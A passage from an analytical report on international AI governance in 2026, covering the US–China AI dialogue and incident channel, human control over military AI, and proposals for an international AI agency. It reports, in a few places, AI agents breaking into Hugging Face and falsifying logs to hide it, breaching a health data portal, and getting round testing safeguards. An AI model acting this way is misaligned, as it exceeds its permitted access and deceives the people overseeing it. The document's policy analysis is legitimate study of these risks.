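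The foreign ministry's department for North America led China's delegation, and Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady its relationship with the United States, much as it had used climate talks. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and concentrated on security risks. American officials complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials complained about limits on chip exports. China also wanted the UN to have the central role in making the rules, which the United States would not endorse.

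The chip dispute, the most obvious explanation for the lack of progress, can't fully account for it. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again on 16 November 2026, three days before the two presidents met, but the AI talks remained scheduled. The Geneva talks may have failed mostly because neither government was worried enough in 2024 to need a result.

The United States and China reached one narrow agreement in 2024. When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima that November, the White House announced that both sides affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs calls this the first time the two leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike. The statement has no legal force and no means of verification. It was also easy to agree to, because neither president is likely to have wanted a machine to take that decision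 from him. Its value is that either government can quote it if the other starts to automate the decision.

Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as "relatively lukewarm" about restarting the safety talks, and for more than a year officials focused mostly on chips. That changed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet formally announced it. When Fox News asked Trump about guardrails, he said he wanted some but that it was "a little hard" to propose them "when we are competing with each other".

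Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. He also mentioned a sudden jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos model. If a government expects criminals to get hold of such a model, it has a reason to talk to its rival that was absent or less pressing at the time of the Geneva talks.

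### An "SI Dialogue" and an "AI Dialogue"

The new talks began in September 2026 as part of a trade negotiation. China's commerce ministry described them as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, chaired the new talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site UDN.

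Xi then made a state visit to Washington. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line. The White House and China's State Council each published a text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

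| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

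Trump dislikes the term "AI", and his administration calls the whole technology "super intelligence". The American name therefore does not mean that the governments are discussing only the much more powerful future systems that OpenAI's founders described with almost the same word in 2023. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, but the Chinese text does not use it.

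The texts otherwise match closely, which is good evidence that both governments accepted talks and an incident channel in principle. Neither text defines an incident or commits either government to disclose anything in particular.

### What an incident channel would need

The channel responds to a problem that became real in 2026. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether somebody had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubted that either government had a clear way to reassure the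 other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him and Stephen Wu, an investor, who asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

Several specialists told VOA how such a channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other country. He suggests technical staff at existing safety institutions could run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and says leaders should be told quickly about an incident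 affecting nuclear command systems.

Triolo's first step, an incident channel, would matter most for oversight. A government can't warn another about an incident that a company has kept to itself, so using the channel honestly would push both countries to make companies report incidents. Even then, each government would choose what to share, whereas an inspector could look for undeclared incidents. The United States and China have gone furthest on an incident channel, which is not among the eight functions that Ho and colleagues listed in the fullest of the 2023 proposals.

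The channel could still be worth having, because it is meant to stop an accident from turning into a conflict, which an inspectorate would not do. Governments can also set it up without settling their arguments about chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

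### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that work on the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

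Chinese ambitions for the round were more detailed. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, relays the views of people close to the Chinese negotiators. They said time had been short in September and the governments planned to take up specifics in November. The piece lists three subjects: a common way to grade risks, including what counts as major; rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information; and a place for AI governance in wider exchanges, with input from more countries. It also calls for consequences for a side that fails to report. This goes beyond anything Bessent described in public, though negotiators may ask for less than a media account does.

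Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is far narrower, and could leave a swarm of drones free to choose its own targets once a commander has approved the operation.

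The Chinese account is broader and vaguer, and does not mention military decisions. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), which follows the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The two versions are compatible, but the promise about military decisions rests mainly on one American official's television interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

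If Bessent's account is right, it still goes further than Lima, because it covers conventional forces as well as nuclear weapons. In the same interview he called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said keeping the American lead was the best defence against them.

The leaders' meeting was separate from the exchange that officials had promised for November. UDN reported that the two governments had chosen 27 November for the exchange and that preparations were under way inside the trade mechanism. Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), also treats the round as still to come, and suggests that the talks turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Both pieces were published before the 27th, so they cannot show whether the delegations met that day or agreed on anything. An agreed definition of an incident would be the clearest sign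 of progress, since the channel cannot work properly without one.

Putting the dialogue inside the trade talks helps because trade negotiators meet often and have their presidents' attention, but it also exposes AI safety to disputes about tariffs and chips. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses, either side could cancel the AI round as an easy way to show displeasure.

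### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. He argued that a few countries and companies held most of the key resources and that AI could become an exclusive game for them. Three days earlier the White House had published a plan to export American AI to its allies, so the two governments were making rival offers to the same countries.

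China said the organisation would promote practical cooperation by helping countries share technology and skills and align their policies and standards. Chinese diplomats described it that week to representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Germany and South Korea. Xi promoted the idea again at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November, as a way to make AI a public good for the world.

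The 2025 proposal named Shanghai as the organisation's likely home but left its membership and legal form to later talks with interested governments. In 2026 Tabassi and colleagues still described China's alternative structure as a hope. A body with member states usually needs a founding charter that they sign and ratify, as the IAEA did. A charter could add duties that the proposal lacked, and its list of founding members would be better evidence of support than speeches.

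As proposed in 2025, China's organisation is closer to the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues suggested for spreading the benefits of AI than to an inspectorate. There is a case for such a body, since developing countries at the UN have asked above all for access and skills, and China has the companies to provide both. But Eisenhower's offer of nuclear technology came with inspections, and Li proposed no such condition.

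The plan fits poorly with China's insistence that the UN should have the central role in governing AI. Chinese officials can answer that a technical body would support the UN, and China did vote for the UN Panel. But a new organisation based in Shanghai would give Beijing more influence over staff and priorities than it has in Geneva. The United States is very unlikely to join, given its objections to the UN Panel. American allies would have to weigh access to Chinese technology against the risk of annoying Washington.

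### Legal force, scope and membership

| Track | Legal force | Scope | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Binding once in force, which cannot happen before February 2027 | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law; defence and most research exempt | Signed, not ratified | Not a signatory |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | None | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
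| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | None | Risks and benefits of AI; warnings about incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | None | Human involvement in military decisions, by the American account | Yes | Yes, in broader words |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed in 2025 | None until governments agree on a charter | Sharing technology and aligning policy | Very unlikely to join | Proposer |

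The only track with a treaty text does not include China. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". However, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for inspections although it was only a political commitment, so an informal agreement between Washington and Beijing could in principle include measurements and visits. Nothing the two governments have announced so far includes either.

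The convention and the presidents' talks hardly overlap in scope. The convention leaves out defence and lets states leave out national security, and the presidents have talked mostly about those subjects. Commercial models that a company has trained but not yet released, the main concern of the people who wanted an inspectorate in 2023, fall largely outside both. The convention mostly exempts models at that stage. Bessent said he expected an exchange on testing them, but he described it as a sharing of best practices, which either government could ignore.

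## The renewed call for an international AI agency in 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution for AI that could set standards and enable verification. None of the summit declarations had gone that far. Such a body could cover models that companies have trained but not released, which the Council of Europe convention and the US–China talks mostly do not cover. The United States and China did not sign, and by the start of December governments had not begun negotiating an agency or a treaty.

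Public positions are better evidence of what governments, companies and scientists will ask for than of what they would accept. Most of the governments that asked for verification in 2026, for example, have no frontier AI company that could be inspected.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

A year earlier, in September 2025, more than 200 people had called on governments to set "red lines", limits on AI that nobody may cross, by the end of 2026. They included ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Maria Ressa, who became co-chair of the UN Panel the following year, announced the appeal at the UN's high-level meeting.

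The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warned of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the large-scale manipulation of people, including children. It said that some advanced systems had already behaved deceptively and were still gaining autonomy. It set such a short deadline because the experts it cited expect human control to become harder to exert within a few years.

Earlier open letters had asked for a pause or for general recognition of the risk, but this one asked for binding international rules. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* notes that Altman and Amodei had backed one of the earlier letters but did not endorse this one. It links their absence to the big companies' preference for non-binding commitments. That is plausible, although some of the companies' senior staff did sign.

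At the start of December 2026, governments were far from meeting the deadline. The closest they had come to a red line was the American and Chinese statements on human control of nuclear and military decisions, neither of which is binding. The signatories had allowed 15 months for a binding agreement, but UN members had recently taken 11 months just to settle the terms of the Panel and the Global Dialogue, which require almost nothing of governments.

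Altman again raised the idea of an AI body like the IAEA at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but the governments there did not propose one. Seven months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, some of the same governments were ready to ask for one.

### What the leaders asked for

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the 2026 Call at UN headquarters. The full text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is less than a page long. The leaders write that capable AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and they make three requests.

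| Addressed to | What the leaders ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess risks | Who makes the testing mandatory, who counts as a qualified evaluator, and what happens when a model fails |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, more transparency, shared reports of serious incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | Which incidents are serious, how quickly to report them, and who pays |
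| UN member states | To build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed | The thresholds, the institution's members, legal basis and budget, and a date |

The first request is slightly odd, because only a government, not a company, can make a test mandatory. The leaders ask governments for common standards but not for a law, which several of those governments could pass at home.

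Of the three powers named in the third request, setting standards is the clearest. "Enable verification" could mean that the institution sends inspectors or that it publishes methods for national institutes to use. The power to convene states is the weakest, since the leaders do not say what the states could do once they had met. The 2026 Call contains nothing like the steps that the IAEA's statute sets out after a breach, or the authority to restrict deployment that OpenAI's founders wanted.

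It also depends on capability thresholds that nobody has set. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists them among the details governments would still have to negotiate.

Some of this vagueness was probably necessary to get 20 countries to agree. A text with numbers and inspection rights would have taken months to write, and Stubb and Støre may have wanted to show first that a group of governments supported creating an institution at all. But they also did not propose a negotiating committee or a date for the next step, so a government could sign without committing to any specific action.

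Støre compared the institution to the IAEA when he launched the initiative, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is not in the text the other leaders signed, so it does not commit them to inspections.

Guterres welcomed the 2026 Call the same day and urged member states to explore an institution with the same three powers, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). In Geneva in July, he had not asked for an agency, but his advisory body had left open the possibility of one if the risks grew. He also encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to share their expertise with the UN Panel, whose members had just published a brief on the loss of human control.

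### Who signed

Twenty-two leaders signed the text at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Twelve of the countries are in Europe, counting Türkiye: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye. The other eight are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

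The sponsors left the text open to others, but it is unclear whether any joined. On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. A country may have signed overnight, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice, since the list of 22 leaders included von der Leyen and two from Finland. In late November, Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* still gave 22 leaders.

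President Macron supports an international organisation for AI, but his name is not on the launch list. Hindustan Times reported that France, Britain, China and the United States were all missing from the signatories. Macron argued for such an organisation when he met Pope Leo XIV a few days after the launch, to keep the best models from ending up in the hands of a few people. 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект*, relaying AFP, quotes Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a rival presidential candidate, praising Macron for joining the Pope, China and some 20 states in proposing such a body. Mélenchon was describing a shared aim rather than listing signatories.

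Italy, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil are not on the launch list either. According to the UN Panel's figures, the signatories had at most a tenth of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters in 2025, so they are asking for oversight of companies that are mostly subject to other countries' laws.

Britain is the most surprising absence from the signatories. Its AI Security Institute does the independent testing that the leaders want, and Burnham was in New York that week to promote it. He was also trying that month to recover the institute's access to American models, which may explain why he did not sign a text that Washington disliked. That explanation is inferred from the timing, and Britain may simply have preferred a forum of its own.

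### The Security Council and the two powers

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate that week, compared with five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common international legal framework for AI. President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

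France, which held the presidency of the Security Council in September, convened ministers there on the 23rd. The Council had discussed AI since 2023, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get, and the Council already deals with weapons. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database.

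The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the Council. Altman told it that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" if AI is to be democratic. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, replied for the United States that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The US government does talk to others about AI. That same month it agreed to an incident channel with China and signed a voluntary accord with six companies, and in November it sent its Treasury secretary to Macron's meeting in Paris. But it refuses to accept an international body with a say over American developers. The British episode suggests that this refusal is more than rhetoric, since the White House was willing to interrupt an ally's tests.

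China's ambassador took the opposite position at the Council, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Beijing has long wanted the UN to have the central role, but this does not amount to support for an inspectorate. It is promoting its own cooperation organisation in Shanghai, and it did not sign a text asking UN members to explore creating an institution. It may object to verification, which would reach Chinese laboratories, or it may not want to follow an initiative led by two NATO members.

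Three days after the Council met, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made the week's most specific legal proposal, telling the Assembly that governments should explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. He thought the world might also need an AI institution that did some of what the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) does in setting technical standards and the IAEA does in verification.

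Balakrishnan acknowledged the difficulty and attributed it to a lack of trust at a time when countries are competing over technology. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that he wanted to begin with scientific cooperation, which governments can manage even when they disagree about rules. They could develop comparable tests and ways to report serious incidents quickly across borders. The network of safety institutes and the US–China channel have each begun part of that work.

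### Paris and Bridgetown in November

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 people, in Paris and by video, to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety. Leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part, as did Altman, Amodei, Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, and Yoshua Bengio. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account.

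The developers promised to tell the public about the capabilities, limits and known risks of their systems, to help qualified outsiders evaluate them, and to have a way to shut the systems down. Together with governments and researchers, they agreed to build a common evaluation framework covering cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

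The French presidency described the text as the first to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response. That is an overstatement, since 16 companies had signed joint commitments in Seoul in 2024, while only seven took part in Paris and several of their promises repeat the Seoul ones. The repository and the work on liability are more useful additions, because outsiders could check whether they exist.

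In November the signatories also agreed to study a specific mechanism for international cooperation, which was less than the international organisation Macron had wanted in September. He wrote afterwards that he had "commitments from everyone" (NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026)), but the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The American Treasury secretary attended, but this does not show that the United States endorsed the text.

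Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries might supervise models in different ways. Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of the G20, the group of large economies, when Britain chairs it in 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, while the 2026 Call has no forum that includes them both.

Two weeks later Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown with more than 250 participants. Guterres called for a multilateral framework by the following year, backed by credible and independent oversight (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). Independent examiners would test advanced models, and countries would report serious incidents to one another. He wanted national approaches that could work together through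 comparable assessments and common terminology, not identical rules everywhere (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026).

The two hosts issued the closing declaration, which Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* calls a political appeal rather than an agreement. The paper found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres wants about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to help poorer countries build AI skills, but the hosts named no donors. His term ends in December, so someone else will have to push to meet the one-year deadline.

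He had earlier set a 2026 deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but that deadline has already slipped. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, governments in Geneva extended their talks on these weapons to 2028.

### A divided vote on the UN's role

The day after Bridgetown, a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which follows the UN's press release, dates the vote to 25 November and gives the result as 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. A Russian report, 72news' *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), gives 24 November and 42 abstentions.

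Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and China, India and Brazil voted for it. The United States and the European Union objected. The United States had objected to the two bodies before, but the EU had welcomed the Panel in February, so it was probably not objecting to the Panel itself. The EU may have objected because Russia sponsored the draft, or because the draft affirmed the UN's central role in discussing AI.

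Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, claimed that most delegations did not believe the countries trying to put off important decisions. But the 79 votes were about 43% of those recorded, because so many governments abstained. The Assembly was due to take its final vote in December.

Governments that agree on the merits of a scientific panel could not agree on a resolution to support it. This is a bad sign for the third request in the 2026 Call, which is addressed to all UN members, because negotiating an agency with access to companies' models would give governments far more to dispute. The Assembly planned an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December to build support ahead of the Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to Biometric Update.

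### Where the 2023 proposers stand

Altman has supported the idea most consistently. He asked for something like the IAEA in 2023 and again in New Delhi, and he told the Security Council that companies should not decide alone. But everything OpenAI has signed is voluntary, including the White House accord and the Paris Call. This does not prove bad faith, because OpenAI cannot create an international authority. A better test of its sincerity would be whether it agreed in advance to let foreign evaluators examine a model even when that delayed a release.

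Amodei has moved further since 2023, when he signed the proposal for a panel with no authority over anyone. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Anthropic had committed to the first step and that Altman had pledged to match it. Biometric Update compares the access Amodei has in mind for the evaluators to an employee's, which is more than national institutes have had.

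The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already faulted Anthropic and OpenAI for weakening their own promises to pause. A company can consistently give up its own promise and ask for a collective one, because a company that pauses alone may just lose its lead. But the position is also convenient, and could suggest that the companies prefer restraint to stay hypothetical. Observers can soon check Amodei's first step by seeing whether the evaluators are in place.

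Industry leaders are divided. The Brussels Times reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed.

Mustafa Suleyman now works at Microsoft, which signed the Paris Call. Demis Hassabis heads the AI laboratory at Google, which signed the White House accord, according to NDTV Profit. Their companies' signatures are weak evidence of what either man now wants from governments.

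### Designs for an institution

Supporters of international control disagree on its form. Gabriel Accascina argues for a UN agency in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026). He says all the UN's substantial work on AI is on the demand side, where people receive AI and live with its effects, rather than the supply side, where laboratories build, test and release it. The IAEA works inside the plants that handle nuclear material, but no UN body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work. Britain and the United States already test models under voluntary agreements, so he asks why the other 191 countries should go without the same assurance.

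Accascina thinks the companies have their own reason to accept outside evaluations, which they can cite as a credential. That was probably true of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. But the US government, not the companies, briefly cut off Britain's access to models in September, even though Britain is one of its closest allies. An agency would need the same government to let international staff examine those models.

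Supporters might answer that an agency could check whether each country's own institute tests models properly, without handling the models itself, much as ICAO audits national aviation regulators. The phrase "enable verification" is broad enough to include that design. The US government would find this easier to accept, but other countries would get less assurance because an American institute would be judging American companies.

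Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the Global Digital Compact, told the podcaster Mark Leon Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some governments of developing countries suspected during those talks that "safety" was a way to block their access to AI, as the nuclear non-proliferation regime limits access to nuclear technology. Dwan now sees more agreement on managing risk. The 2026 Call acknowledges the worry by asking for access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region, but the IAEA's founders offered the technology itself. Guterres's fund would come closer to offering the technology, but it has no money.

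Singapore's framework convention would start with principles and institutions and leave the details for later, as governments did with climate change. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, wants the General Assembly to open negotiations, and 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration by 23 November. A framework's weakness is that governments can stop after the first step and claim to have acted. Biometric Update asks whether one country would recognise an evaluation done in another, and whether an international body could enforce anything itself. A convention would leave both questions open. The climate convention at least committed its members to meet regularly, which neither the 2026 Call nor the Paris Call does.

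A coalition of middle powers could act without waiting for the two largest powers. The signatories of the 2026 Call could agree on common tests and refuse to buy or admit models that had not passed them. They have few frontier developers of their own, but they would have some power as customers, because a company whose models failed the tests would lose their business. Mottley made a related demand in Bridgetown, that her government be able to switch off any system it buys, as a condition of purchase. Barbados is unlikely to get that alone, but Germany, Canada and Singapore might if they negotiated together.

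The coalition's other source of power is the supply of chips. The Netherlands, which signed, is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Using that power would mean confronting the United States or China, which no signatory has proposed. Washington can also cut off the customers' access to American models, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026.

The most drastic proposal is an international ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* describes a statement whose signatories want a prohibition until the public approves and there is broad scientific consensus that the technology is safe. Balakrishnan made the usual objection in New York, that it is "too late to call for a halt" given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies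 that already have frontier models. Altman and his colleagues argued in 2023 that enforcing a ban would take something like global surveillance.

A ban on very large training runs may be easier to check than a licence. Inspectors would only have to establish that nobody is doing such a run, whereas a licence requires them to judge how safely a company built and released a model. The chip registry that Belfield proposed was designed for that simpler check. Rivalry is also a weaker objection than it was, now that even Amodei wants the industry to slow down together. But the size limit would have to keep falling as algorithms improved, and would eventually restrict ordinary research.

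The conditions for lifting the ban would also be hard to meet. The experts on the Safety Report disagree widely about loss of control, and a "broad scientific consensus" could be decades away. Some supporters might be content with that, but governments would hesitate to sign a temporary ban that might never end. Even the term "super intelligence" is a problem, because the Trump administration now uses it for AI in general, and a treaty would need a definition that Washington and Beijing both accepted.

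Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the search for a new institution is a distraction. He told reporters after the launch of the 2026 Call that governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could already enforce European legislation and the laws against hacking. He expects the threat of prison for executives and fines in the billions to end the companies' recklessness quickly.

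If governments moved as fast as they did in creating the International Atomic Energy Agency after Eisenhower's 1953 speech, an AI agency proposed in September 2026 would open in the spring of 2030. Existing law would have covered much of what alarmed the leaders, since breaking into other people's computers is a crime in most of their countries. But prosecutors usually act after the damage, and European officials cannot prosecute a Chinese laboratory for an unreleased model they don't know about. Governments could enforce the laws they have while they negotiate, and several signatories of the 2026 Call are EU members that could start with the AI Act.
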